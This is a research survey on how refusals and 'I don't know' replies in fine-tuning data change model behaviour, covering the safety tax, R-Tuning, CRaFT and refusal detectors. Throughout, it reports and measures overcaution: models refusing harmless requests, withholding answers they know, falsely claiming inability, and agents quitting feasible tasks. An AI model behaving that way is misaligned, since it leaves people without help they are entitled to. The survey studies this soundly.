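An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, studied what fine-tuning teaches by removing the requests from the training data. In their method, Response Tuning, each training example is a marker that opens the assistant's turn, followed by a reply, so the model learns what replies look like without seeing the requests they answer. At test time, it receives requests as usual.

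These models still followed instructions. Human raters judged 97% of the replies from a Llama-3.1-8B model trained this way on Alpaca acceptable, compared with 99% after ordinary fine-tuning and 5% for the base model. The gap was wider on InFoBench, which breaks complicated requests into separate requirements. The model met 69% of these, compared with 77% after ordinary fine-tuning and 36% for the base model. Training on requests paired with replies helps with details, but most of the ability to fit a reply to a request seems to come from pretraining.

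In the same experiments, An and colleagues fine-tuned four base models on three datasets, with and without the requests. All 24 resulting models averaged lower than their base models on six general benchmarks, even though the researchers had added no refusals to the data. A drop below the base model is therefore weak evidence that refusals caused it.

If fine-tuning mainly teaches which replies are usual, then a dataset with many refusals should teach that refusing is usual, even for requests unlike the ones refused. This is an inference from Response Tuning and not a claim that An and colleagues make. A simple model gives an idea of the size. Let *r* be the refusal share, and let *L*(*x*) stand for how much better a refusal fits the request *x* than an answer does, as judged from pretraining. By Bayes' rule, the odds of refusing would be

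$$\frac{p(\text{refuse}\mid x)}{p(\text{answer}\mid x)} = \frac{r}{1-r}\;L(x)$$

Raising the share of refusals in the fine-tuning data from 5% to a third multiplies the odds of a refusal by 9.5. If the model used to refuse a harmless request 1% of the time, it would then refuse it about 9% of the time. For a harmful request, the refusal rate would rise from 50% to 90%.

An and colleagues partly tested this by adding 100, 200 or 500 refusals to 1,000 ordinary replies, again without any requests. With 500 refusals, a third of the training replies were refusals, and the data didn't directly show what they were declining. Llama-3.1-8B, trained with replies from the LIMA dataset, went from refusing 26% of AdvBench's harmful requests to 96%, and its false refusals on XSTest rose from 12% to 29%. Across the three larger base models and all three datasets, false refusals rose from 10% to 19% on average,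 with increases in eight of the nine combinations.

Most of the models' refusals were appropriate, but they also refused some harmless requests. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same mixtures, which shows the models the request behind each refusal, did not reduce these false refusals. They averaged 7% without added refusals and 19% with 500, the same 19% as when the requests were left out. An and colleagues didn't report how well the models trained with refusals handled the tasks they attempted.

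### The safety tax on reasoning models

Losses were much larger in reasoning models. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned all the weights of s1.1-32B, a model already trained to reason, on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. They went through the data five times and mixed in no ordinary tasks.

They compared two sets of refusals. In DirectRefusal, which they built themselves, the chain of thought is always the same sentence, "I should not answer this question!" In SafeChain, the model reads a long, varied deliberation before each refusal. The table also shows the model from which s1.1-32B was made, before its reasoning training:

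| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 30.8% |

AIME24 and MATH500 are mathematics tests, and GPQA tests graduate-level science. DirectRefusal erased all the gains from reasoning training on all three. SafeChain lowered the scores much less than DirectRefusal but also left the model far less safe. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the drop from 40% to 30% is a difference of three problems. In two other 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, DirectRefusal lowered the GPQA score by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered it by 8 points in one and by 1 point, or two questions, in the other.

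Huang and colleagues named this loss the safety tax and described the trade-off as seemingly unavoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) uses the stronger word "inevitably" in its definition of the term. Later experiments show that the size of the loss depends heavily on how the refusals are written and how the model is trained.

### The same refusals at a lower cost

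Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that the damage comes from training on text unlike the model's own. They asked s1.1-7B to put the reasoning and the refusals of three safety datasets into its own words, and then trained it on either the original or the rewritten version. If a rewrite failed their checks, they kept the original text. Reasoning here is the average score on GPQA, MATH500, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, and safety is the average share of safe replies on three sets of harmful requests:

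| Training data | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten | Safety, original text | Safety, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (s1.1-7B) | 57.8% | – | 38.3% | – |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

With DirectRefusal, rewriting recovered 30 of the 39 points lost while the model still refused almost all harmful requests, so refusing in itself can't explain the loss of those 30 points. Xie and colleagues attribute the recovery to the familiar wording, but rewriting probably also replaced a single fixed sentence of thought with longer, more varied reasoning. Either change could have kept the model thinking before it answers.

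The loss in reasoning disappeared when Xie and colleagues trained a small set of added weights at a lower learning rate on the rewritten DirectRefusal data. Safety rose from 38.3% to 98.7%, and the reasoning average went from 57.8% to 59.2%. The original data had no effect on safety in that setup, so it can't serve as a comparison.

Some of the reported figures are unstable. Two experiments used 600 unrewritten refusals, but the reported reasoning accuracy was 16.4% in one and 29.0% in the other. Every reply was also cut off at 5,000 tokens, including thinking. On MMLU-Pro, s1.1-7B scored 28.7% before any safety training, half the score of an ordinary 7B chat model. Many of its replies may have reached the limit before giving an answer, and these would also score zero without being wrong.

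Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, found equally large losses in ordinary chat models, with data that was only half harmful. They took 10,000 examples from WildJailbreak, 5,000 of them with benign requests, and trained weights in the models' attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens. In one variant they trained a random quarter of the heads. In another they trained all of them but removed from each safety update the part that conflicted with performance on MMLU questions. The results are averages over three runs:

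| Model | Training | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 87.4% | 44.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | All heads | 20.8% | 19.2% | 46.3% | 90.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random quarter | 75.7% | 39.7% | 52.6% | 94.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Conflicts removed | 71.0% | 41.6% | 57.9% | 89.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 91.0% | 67.4% | 68.6% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | All heads | 24.2% | 26.8% | 67.8% | 88.7% |
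| Qwen2.5-7B | Random quarter | 71.4% | 61.7% | 67.4% | 78.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Conflicts removed | 88.2% | 60.4% | 67.5% | 77.0% |

For Llama, training fewer heads on the same data produced a safer model that also kept most of its mathematical ability. Qwen kept its mathematical ability only with some reduction in safety. Cai and colleagues did not train on the benign half alone, so we can't tell whether the refusals caused the losses. The benign replies might also have taught the models to answer differently.

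The smallest losses come from Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*. They tested three reasoning models that DeepSeek had made by training Qwen models on the output of its R1 model, and averaged five tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge:

| Model size | Before | After 100 reasoned refusals | After STAR-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.9% | 45.4% | 43.5% |
| 7B | 65.5% | 63.9% | 61.5% |
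| 14B | 73.4% | 73.1% | 68.7% |

A hundred refusals lowered scores by at most 1.6 points, and STAR-1 lowered them by between 2.5 and 4.7. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, STAR-1 lowered s1.1-7B's score by 17 points. The two groups used different benchmarks and starting models, so it isn't clear which difference matters most. Huang and colleagues offer one possible explanation. SafeChain's reasoning came from a DeepSeek R1 model, and SafeChain did the least damage to a model that had learned to reason from R1.

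### Wrong answers or declined ones

None of these experiments on the safety tax reports declined problems separately from wrong answers in its main results. Recording the difference isn't difficult. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) reports how many outputs contain a final answer separately from how many answers are unsafe. But its method trains on rewards, so its results don't show how training a model to imitate refusals affects it.

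Refusals alone probably don't explain why s1.1-7B's MATH500 score fell from 81.4% to 10.2% after DirectRefusal. As a rough check, the formula at the start of this section implies the model would have had to refuse 87% of the problems if it answered the rest as accurately as before. The same training made it refuse only about half of XSTest's safe prompts, which look far more dangerous than mathematics problems. This comparison isn't conclusive, because a model can refuse mathematics more often than other requests. The Llama 3 model in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* refused 96% of school mathematics problems but only 57% of general requests.

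Cai and colleagues give examples of both failures in models they had trained on all heads. One model answered a question about the number of frogs in two lakes with 66 instead of 81, and showed no working. Another responded to a question about how much a babysitter earns in 50 minutes at $12 an hour with an apology and a statement that it could not answer. They don't report how common each failure was.

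Qwen lost 67 points on GSM8K, where it had to write a step-by-step solution, but less than one point on MMLU, where it had to give only a letter. This suggests that in the bad attempts the model still had its knowledge but either declined to write out solutions or skipped the steps. DirectRefusal could have a similar effect on a reasoning model, because it contains a thousand examples in which the thinking stops after one sentence.

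### Which harm the evidence supports

Of the two harms, refusing harmless requests has much stronger evidence. The clearest comparison comes from the 7B model that Sun and colleagues trained on STAR-1. It lost four points on the general tests, while its false refusals rose from 3% to 30% on XSTest, from 3% to 24% on OKTest and from 8% to 51% on FalseReject. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) separately reports a rise from 1.6% to 36.4% on XSTest for the same model and dataset. Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on only ten examples from DirectRefusal, and the share of XSTest's safe prompts that it answered fell from 100% to 52%.

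Training a reasoning model on little besides refusals, especially refusals with almost no reasoning, may make its attempts at problems worse. The losses can be very large, but they shrink or vanish when the text or the training method changes, and nobody has cleanly separated them from the effect of declined answers. The evidence that a small share of refusals in an ordinary fine-tuning set causes similar harm is weak. It comes mainly from *The Poison of Alignment*, while adding up to 2,000 safety examples in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* left multiple-choice scores almost unchanged.

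It is still largely unknown whether refusals make models worse at following detailed instructions. None of these experiments has among its main benchmarks IFEval, a standard test with requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit. An and colleagues used InFoBench only on models without added refusals. The nearest measurement comes from Qi and colleagues, whose safety training lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's win rate on general requests by about two points.

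## Replies that say "I don't know" or "I can't do that"

Developers train models to say "I don't know" so that they invent fewer answers. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) trace part of the problem to ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a model to answer every question, even about facts it never learned in pretraining, and so teaches it to guess. For example, when asked where Blaine Willenborg was born, one of their conventionally trained models answered New York instead of the correct answer, Miami.

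"I don't know" is a good training target only for a model that doesn't know the answer, so the developer first has to find out what the model knows. This step isn't needed for a refusal to help with a burglary, which can be a good target for any model.

### R-Tuning step by step

R-Tuning does this by testing the model on its own training questions:

1. The model answers every question once, and a program compares each answer with the reference answer.
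2. Questions answered correctly go into a "certain" set and the rest into an "uncertain" set.
3. In the main version, every example keeps its correct answer. A follow-up question then asks whether the model is sure, and the target is "I am sure" for the first set and "I am unsure" for the second. In a variant, the uncertain questions lose their answers, and one of 16 expressions of uncertainty becomes the whole reply.
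4. The model trains on the result with the usual SFT loss.

Only the variant adds refusals to the data. Zhang and colleagues report how many questions its models answered and how many of those answers were right, from which the shares of all questions follow. The tests are ParaRel, which asks for simple facts, and MMLU, both with topics that the training data covered:

| Test and model | Variant: correct | Variant: wrong | Variant: declined | Ordinary fine-tuning: correct | Ordinary fine-tuning: wrong |
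|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, LLaMA 7B | 38% | 6% | 56% | 64% | 36% |
| ParaRel, LLaMA 13B | 38% | 6% | 56% | 67% | 33% |
| MMLU, LLaMA 7B | 4% | 5% | 90% | 33% | 67% |
| MMLU, LLaMA 13B | 24% | 18% | 57% | 43% | 57% |

Both wrong and correct answers became much rarer. On MMLU, LLaMA 7B declined to answer nine in ten questions. It had scored 27% before fine-tuning, so about three quarters of its training targets would have been refusals. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so many of its "certain" questions were probably lucky guesses.

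The ParaRel results suggest a different problem. LLaMA 7B answered 38% of the test questions correctly before any fine-tuning and 64% after ordinary fine-tuning on other questions. Testing the model before fine-tuning therefore missed much of what it could learn to answer, and the variant labelled such questions as unknown.

Some of the 16 expressions, such as "It is not known" and "There is no scientific evidence", also make claims about the world that are false if only the model lacks the information. The trained variant said that Willenborg's birthplace "is not known" and that it is impossible to know where Hippolyte Le Bas died, though he died in Paris. "I'm not sure", which is also on the list, would have been accurate.

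With the main version, LLaMA 7B declined 95% to 99% of questions that have no answer, such as how long an invented animal lives, depending on the test. After ordinary fine-tuning, it declined 18% to 35%. But these tests contain only unanswerable questions, so a model that always declined would score 100%.

### Static and dynamic conflicts

*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways that labels based on correctness cause needless refusals.

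In a static conflict, similar questions have opposite labels. Suppose a model can name the capital of Chad but not the capital of Togo. The two questions differ by one word and produce nearly the same activations, but the target reply is the answer for Chad and "I don't know" for Togo. Training on the Togo question also affects how the model responds to the Chad question, so it may start declining questions about capitals it knows.

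To measure such conflicts, Zhu and colleagues compare the activations of questions at the model's last layer. They count the share of "I don't know" questions that have at least one close neighbour among the answered ones:

$$\text{conflict rate} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{idk}}|}\sum_{i \in D_{\text{idk}}} \mathbf{1}\Bigl(\max_{j \in D_{\text{ans}}} \cos(r_i, r_j) > \tau\Bigr)$$

Here *r* is the list of activations for a question, and *D*_idk and *D*_ans are the sets of questions labelled unknown and known. The indicator **1** equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. They found substantial conflict rates across models and datasets even with the threshold τ at 0.97, where only near-identical activations count.

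These conflicts arise because an answer can change from right to wrong when almost nothing else changes. For example, a model might give the right answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.52, a wrong one 0.44 and the other two 0.02 each. With a cut-off of 0.5, the question counts as known. If the first two probabilities are swapped, it counts as unknown, although the model is exactly as uncertain as before.

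A dynamic conflict develops during training. Suppose a model first names the wrong author for a novel, so the question is labeled "I don't know". Fine-tuning on other questions then helps the model retrieve what it learned in pretraining, and halfway through training it would name the right author. The label hasn't changed, so each further pass over the data teaches the model to withhold a correct answer.

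To see how often this happens, Zhu and colleagues briefly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on questions it already answered well, which should teach it few new facts. On MMLU, the probability of the right option rose for 69% of the questions that had started below 0.5. Zhu and colleagues stress this figure, but it includes rises as small as 0.20 to 0.21. On TriviaQA, a set of open-ended quiz questions, the matching figure in the appendix is only 12%. Correctness on TriviaQA is the share of ten sampled answers that are right, so small improvements often don't show up.

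### How CRaFT selects its examples

Zhu and colleagues' remedy, CRaFT, has two stages. In the first, it measures the model's correctness and certainty on every question. For multiple-choice questions, certainty is the negative entropy of the probabilities the model gives to the options. For open questions, it is the average similarity between the ten sampled answers. CRaFT then runs the brief "rehearsal" training just described, on about 1,000 questions, and measures correctness again.

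The second stage builds the training set and discards the doubtful cases:

- **Answered questions** must be above the correctness cut-off. CRaFT keeps those on which the model is most certain.
- **"I don't know" questions** must be below the cut-off, and their correctness must have fallen during rehearsal. CRaFT keeps those on which the model is least certain.

The certainty rule separates the two groups and reduces static conflicts, while the rehearsal rule removes questions that the model is learning to answer. The original model then trains on the selected set. The table shows the shares of correct, wrong and declined answers for Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

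| Test | Original model | Labels from correctness alone | CRaFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 66.8 / 33.1 / 0 | 63.9 / 21.6 / 14.5 | 53.3 / 9.6 / 37.1 |
| TriviaQA | 66.8 / 33.2 / 0 | 45.4 / 13.2 / 41.4 | 43.5 / 10.9 / 45.6 |
| Natural Questions | 40.3 / 59.7 / 0 | 17.2 / 25.6 / 57.2 | 19.0 / 27.5 / 53.5 |

CRaFT was meant to reduce needless refusals, but on MMLU it more than doubled the number of refusals. Across two models and four tests, it gave fewer correct answers than the simpler method in seven of eight cases. Its advantage is that it also gave fewer wrong answers. On Natural Questions, which supplied none of the training data, the original model answered correctly more than twice as often as either trained version.

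Both methods used four "I don't know" examples for every example with an answer. Refusals therefore made up 80% of the training data, and a model trained on that mix would almost certainly learn to decline too often, however good the labels were. The main experiments kept this ratio fixed, so they can't separate the needless refusals caused by conflicts from those caused by the ratio.

### What a wrong answer costs

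Whether CRaFT is an improvement depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer. Zhu and colleagues combine the two in a Truthful Helpfulness Score. They define it geometrically, but it simplifies to

$$\text{THS} = C - \frac{C_0}{W_0}\,W$$

*C* and *W* are the shares of correct and wrong answers after training, and *C*₀ and *W*₀ are the shares before it. The original model scores zero, and so does a model that declines questions at random, because it loses correct and wrong answers in the same proportion. CRaFT scores 34.0 on MMLU, compared with 20.4 for training with labels based on correctness alone.

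The score also sets the penalty for a wrong answer. The original model was right about twice as often as it was wrong on MMLU, so each wrong answer there cancels two correct ones. On Natural Questions, each wrong answer cancels only two thirds of a correct one. The penalty does not depend on who the users are or what they need.

A developer could set the price directly. If a correct answer is worth 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −*k*, then a model whose answer is right with probability *p* should give it only when

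$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

If *k* is the penalty for a wrong answer relative to the credit for a correct one, then at *k* = 1 the model should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. At *k* = 9 it needs to be 90% sure. On MMLU, moving from the simpler method to CRaFT reduces correct answers by 10.6 points and wrong ones by 12 points, so CRaFT is better if *k* is above 0.88. In a pub quiz, where a blank earns no more than a mistake, *k* is zero and "I don't know" is never the best reply. For a question about drug doses, *k* should be very high.

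The cut-off for "known" therefore depends partly on how bad a wrong answer is judged to be. In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024), Cheng, Sun and colleagues counted a question as known only if Llama-2-7B-Chat answered it correctly in all ten attempts, so a question it got right nine times counted as unknown. By the formula, declining such a question makes sense only if *k* is at least 9.

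After SFT on these labels, the model declined 65% of TriviaQA's test questions, including some that had been counted as known, which made up 19% of the whole test set. Cheng and colleagues also used preference training, in which they trained the model to prefer its own correct answer to "I don't know" on known questions, and to prefer "I don't know" to its own answer on unknown ones. This recovered some of the lost correct answers, which rose from 29% after SFT to 39%. Unlike SFT, preference pairs can mark a needless "I don't know" as worse than an answer.

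More recent models face the same trade-off. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft, giving them pages from its wiki as it stood in March 2025. The pages could not answer 300 of the questions, which concerned features documented only later. The study also tested three models that other researchers had fine-tuned to abstain. One of these, Trust-Align 3B, replied that it did not have the answer on 89% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 36% for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the model it was fine-tuned from. But it attempted only 44% of the answerable ones. Models without such training reached similar combinations of the two rates, so fine-tuning had made the three models more cautious without making them better at distinguishing answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

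Newer and larger models were not reliably better at admitting gaps in their knowledge. When the models had no wiki pages to consult, step-by-step thinking significantly reduced how often 8 of 13 models admitted gaps, and increased it in none. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that training models to reason makes them worse at noticing when a task lacks necessary information. Rewarding them for identifying the missing information improved this ability in four model families.

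### Why one model's labels don't fit another

Suppose two models each know the answers to 500 of 1,000 questions and have 400 of these in common. If a developer trains the second model on labels based on what the first one knows, it learns to decline 100 questions it could answer. It also learns to guess at 100 questions it can't answer, which R-Tuning was designed to prevent.

Cheng and colleagues tried this with Llama-2-7B-Chat, using labels based on the knowledge of two other models of the same size. They judged every refusal by what Llama itself had known:

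| Source of the labels | Correct answers | Justified refusals | Needless refusals | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 28.6% | 46.2% | 19.2% | 6.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 18.4% | 50.7% | 27.7% | 3.3% |
| Baichuan2-7B-Chat | 8.9% | 53.1% | 36.4% | 1.7% |

With Baichuan's labels, the model answered fewer than a third as many questions correctly as it did with its own. Some of this loss occurred because the borrowed datasets also contained more "I don't know" replies. Cheng and colleagues didn't equalise the share of these replies across the datasets, so the experiment can't separate the effect of wrong labels from that of more refusals.

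A dynamic conflict is the same problem within one model. The model's knowledge changes during training and no longer matches the labels made at the start. The correct labels can also change while the weights stay fixed, because what a model can answer may depend on the documents it looks up first. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) applied R-Tuning to models of this kind.

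Labels that describe the question are easier to share between models. For example, nobody knows how long it will be before artificial intelligence takes over the world, so "I don't know" suits any model. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced the replies to 2.5% of their SFT examples with various ways of saying "I don't know". All four models they trained then abstained more often on questions without a known answer. The effect was larger when they chose the examples by estimated influence on abstention rather than at random. It was largest on questions with no known answer or a false premise, the two kinds they had used to estimate that influence, so the models had not just become more reluctant to answer in general.

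*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a recipe that uses both kinds of label. Its developers generated factual questions from public sources and marked a question "IDK" if public information can't reliably settle it, for example because the answer depends on the source or the date. They then sampled four replies to each question with a prompt that allowed abstaining, and kept only fully correct answers and abstentions. The "IDK" labels don't depend on any model's knowledge, but the sampled abstentions do, so they fit best when the model that generates the replies is also the one being trained.

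The wording of an abstention can also make it more useful. The fine-tuning data for *Abstain-R1* (2026) follows an "abstain first, then clarify" pattern, in which the reply declines to guess, then names the missing information or asks for it, so users can at least act on it. But Abstain-R1 was one of the three models that Thakur and colleagues tested, and it too attempted fewer answerable questions than its starting model.

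### Inability copied from another model

Statements about a model's tools or dates are even less likely to be true of another model than statements about its knowledge. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) gives real examples of ChatGPT telling undergraduates that it could not run code, browse or look up current tax rates in Canada. Students who received messages declaring an inability, a category that also includes policy refusals, were less likely to return.

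Many of these replies were probably true of the assistant that gave them, but they can be false for a student model with more tools or newer training data.

*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) points out that an assistant's ability to search the web depends on its deployment, since a developer can connect the same model to a search tool or leave it without one. An SFT example that pairs a question about today's share price with "I can't browse" doesn't show which tools were available. The model can only learn to associate the refusal with share prices, and it may repeat the refusal when it has a search tool.

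A developer can avoid this by listing the available tools in the request and varying the list. The target response to a question about share prices is then a search when the search tool is listed and a statement of inability when it isn't. These examples are correct for any student model because the reason for the refusal is in the text. A developer can't list a model's factual knowledge in this way.

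Developers have been removing copied statements for years. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) searched for phrases such as "as a large language model" to catch text that contributors had pasted from ChatGPT. For *OLMo 2 32B* (2025), Ai2 removed SFT examples that mentioned a date cutoff left over from generating synthetic data, and did the same for the preferred replies in its preference data.

Removing an outdated cutoff doesn't teach the student how to handle events after its own cutoff. Thakur and colleagues asked Qwen3 32B, with thinking switched on, how much protection copper horse armour gives in Minecraft. The game's wiki documented the item only after the model's cutoff. The model replied that the item did not exist and would give no protection. It would have been correct to reply that its information might be out of date. The prompt didn't include a warning that the game might have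 changed, and Thakur and colleagues haven't tested whether adding one would help.

Conversation logs can also teach the opposite mistake. *User Misconceptions* found that the assistants in WildChat refused 63% of requests for output other than text but rarely refused requests that assumed internet access. The assistants also sometimes claimed abilities they lacked. A model trained on these replies could learn to falsely claim that it has visited a website.

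### Agents that stop too soon or too late

For agents, which use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, a false "I can't do that" ends work that could have succeeded. Recent studies have mostly measured the opposite error, in which an agent keeps working on a task it can't complete. *Just Do It!?* (2025) describes an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 that was asked for a YouTube video uploaded 46 years ago. It sorted the videos by date and kept scrolling, even though no such video could exist because YouTube was founded in 2005. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) removes something a task requires, such as a tool, and records how often agents continue anyway. It also compares the effort saved by stopping early with the effort wasted on failed attempts.

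An agent trained to say that it can't do a task would score well on these tests even if it also gave up on tasks it could finish. Only feasible tasks can reveal that problem. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) includes both feasible and infeasible tasks. Some are impossible or ambiguous from the start, while others have an obstacle that the agent can discover only after it begins. The benchmark also separates whether a task is feasible from whether a particular agent succeeds at it. Training labels for agents need the same distinction. If a developer marked every failed task as impossible, as R-Tuning marks every wrong answer as unknown, the agent would learn to decline feasible tasks that it had done badly.

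## How refusals are detected in a dataset

To correct bad refusals, developers first have to find them, sometimes among millions of replies. They mostly use phrase lists, similarity search, trained classifiers and LLM judges, listed here from cheapest to most expensive. These methods all examine the text of an entry, whereas probes and influence scores rank examples by their effect on a model.

### Why rare refusals lead to false alarms

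A detector can miss refusals or flag ordinary replies. Its recall is the share of refusals that it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of ordinary replies that it flags. Suppose a dataset of 100,000 entries contains 2,000 refusals, and a detector has 95% recall and a 2% false alarm rate. The detector would flag 1,900 refusals and 1,960 ordinary replies. A developer who deleted every flagged entry would delete more ordinary replies than refusals.

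The share of flags that are correct is the detector's precision. If π is the refusal share, *R* the recall and *F* the false alarm rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

Precision is 49% in this example. If half of the entries were refusals, the same detector would have a precision of 98%, so precision measured on a balanced test set is far too optimistic for most fine-tuning data. To reach 90% precision with 2,000 refusals in 100,000 entries, the detector would need a false alarm rate of about 0.2%.

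### Phrase lists

A phrase list takes the text of a reply and flags it if it contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Some lists match only the start of the reply. This costs almost nothing, even for millions of entries, but several common kinds of reply defeat it:

| Case | Reply | Result with a list containing "sorry" and "I cannot" |
|---|---|---|
| Apology, then an answer | I am sorry to hear about the discomfort you are feeling. You should... | Wrongly flagged |
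| Quoted refusal | (The user asked for a note declining an invitation.) Dear Ana, I cannot come on Friday. | Wrongly flagged |
| Polite deflection | That is a delicate subject. Perhaps we could talk about the history of chemistry? | Missed |
| Another language | Lo siento, pero no puedo ayudar con eso. | Missed |

The reply about discomfort comes from *sudoLLM* (2025), which found string matching inadequate and used a language model instead. The other three are invented.

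Longer phrase lists find more refusals but also flag more ordinary answers. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) lists 22 phrases that mark a reply as a refusal wherever they appear, including "illegal" and "harmful". An accurate answer about whether it is illegal to keep a fox would count as a refusal. Si and colleagues' list included "I don't", which occurs in many ordinary answers, so they added a human review.

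Comparisons with human labels show that phrase lists and patterns can miss refusals or label too many replies as refusals. In *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), a phrase list found only 36% of the refusals among 50 replies but had no false positives. The patterns in *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) matched the majority human label on 80% of replies and labelled more replies as refusals than people did.

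The position of the phrase helps separate refusals from answers. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) describes a hand check of 67 flagged replies, of which 63 were refusals. All 54 replies that opened with the phrase were refusals. The four errors were among the 13 replies with the phrase further on, and were substantive answers of at least 495 characters. Matching only the opening would have removed these errors but also missed nine refusals. A phrase list with straight apostrophes also doesn't match "can’t" with a curly one.

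That precision of 94% came from an easy case, because a single model, Llama 3.1, had written all 63 refusals. Phrase lists do far worse on a large and varied training set. *CompOrca* (Glass and Miron, 2026) used an LLM judge to label all 4,233,923 entries of OpenOrca, a public set of replies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It then tested a popular list of 13 refusal openings, written to score attempts to trick models into giving harmful answers. Against the judge's labels, the list had 6.3% recall and 12.6% precision.

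The list misses some refusals because Glass and Miron define the term broadly, counting any reply that does not deliver the requested content, such as "The context does not provide an answer to the question." The list was never meant to find such replies, but a developer who wants to know how often the training data teaches a model not to answer would need to find them.

### Searching for replies like known refusals

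An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. This makes it possible to search for refusals without specifying their wording. Von Recum and colleagues used the following procedure on public fine-tuning and preference data:

1. They searched a small part of the data by hand and with a language model to collect some seed refusals.
2. They computed an embedding for every entry.
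3. They averaged the embeddings of the seeds and looked for entries whose cosine similarity to this average was above a threshold.
4. They took the closest candidates, had a language model check each one, and added the confirmed refusals to the seeds.
5. They repeated the search with the larger set of seeds for a fixed number of rounds.

The similarity search produces a ranking, so someone has to choose a cut-off and check the candidates above it. The search typically misses refusals that are unlike the seeds. If most seeds are safety refusals, their average will be close to other safety refusals, and a refusal such as "No input was provided" may rank too low to be checked. Checking removes false positives but can't recover refusals below the cut-off. Von Recum and colleagues don't report what share of the refusals their search found.

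They collected 8,650 entries and list these sources:

| Source | Refusals collected |
|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M (logged conversations) | 4,894 |
| OpenOrca | 1,315 |
| Natural Instructions | 1,182 |
| ShareGPT, English part | 884 |
| Alpaca | 120 |
| Dolly | 27 |

The listed counts add up to 8,422, and the paper doesn't explain the other 228. They are counts of refusals collected, not refusal rates, and they depend on the seeds, the threshold, the number of rounds and the size of each source. Glass and Miron's judge found 54,004 noncompliant replies in OpenOrca even under a strict rule, 41 times as many as von Recum and colleagues collected from it, though Glass and Miron's definition is somewhat wider. The table is therefore not evidence that OpenOrca contains few refusals or that LMSYS-Chat-1M contains nearly four times as many.

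### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier takes a reply, usually together with the request, and returns a label and a confidence score. Nous Research's *Minos v1* (2025) is a small open classifier trained on 387,134 examples. Nous Research uses it to keep refusals out of its synthetic data. The model card gives no error rates, but others have measured them.

A developer who publishes as natong19, in *Refusal Classifier*, compared five classifiers on 2,900 refusals and 2,900 other replies. Glass and Miron tested several on OpenOrca, with recall measured on human labels and precision on the judge's labels for the whole corpus:

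| Classifier | Recall, natong19's test | False alarms, natong19's test | Recall, OpenOrca | Precision, OpenOrca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI's DistilRoBERTa | 22.9% | 0.3% | 1.7% | 14.8% |
| Do-Not-Answer Longformer | – | – | 0.4% | 26.0% |
| Minos v1 | 95.9% | 3.6% | 17.0% | 21.5% |
| WildGuard | – | – | 94.1% | 19.5% |

Minos found 96% of the refusals in one test and 17% in the other, probably because OpenOrca's noncompliant replies are mostly statements that a passage lacks the answer, while Minos was trained on replies that decline a request. natong19's classifier reached 99.1% recall with 0.9% false alarms, but its test set reflects its developer's preferences. Other classifiers and language models supplied the labels, and disclaimers count as refusals, so "Sure! However, it's important to note that the following content is purely fictional" is a refusal even though it promises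 a story.

WildGuard found nearly all of the noncompliant replies in OpenOrca. But it flagged 378,318 entries, and its measured precision implies that it wrongly flagged about 5% of the compliant ones. Some of these may be real refusals that the judge missed, in which case the measured figure somewhat underestimates WildGuard's precision.

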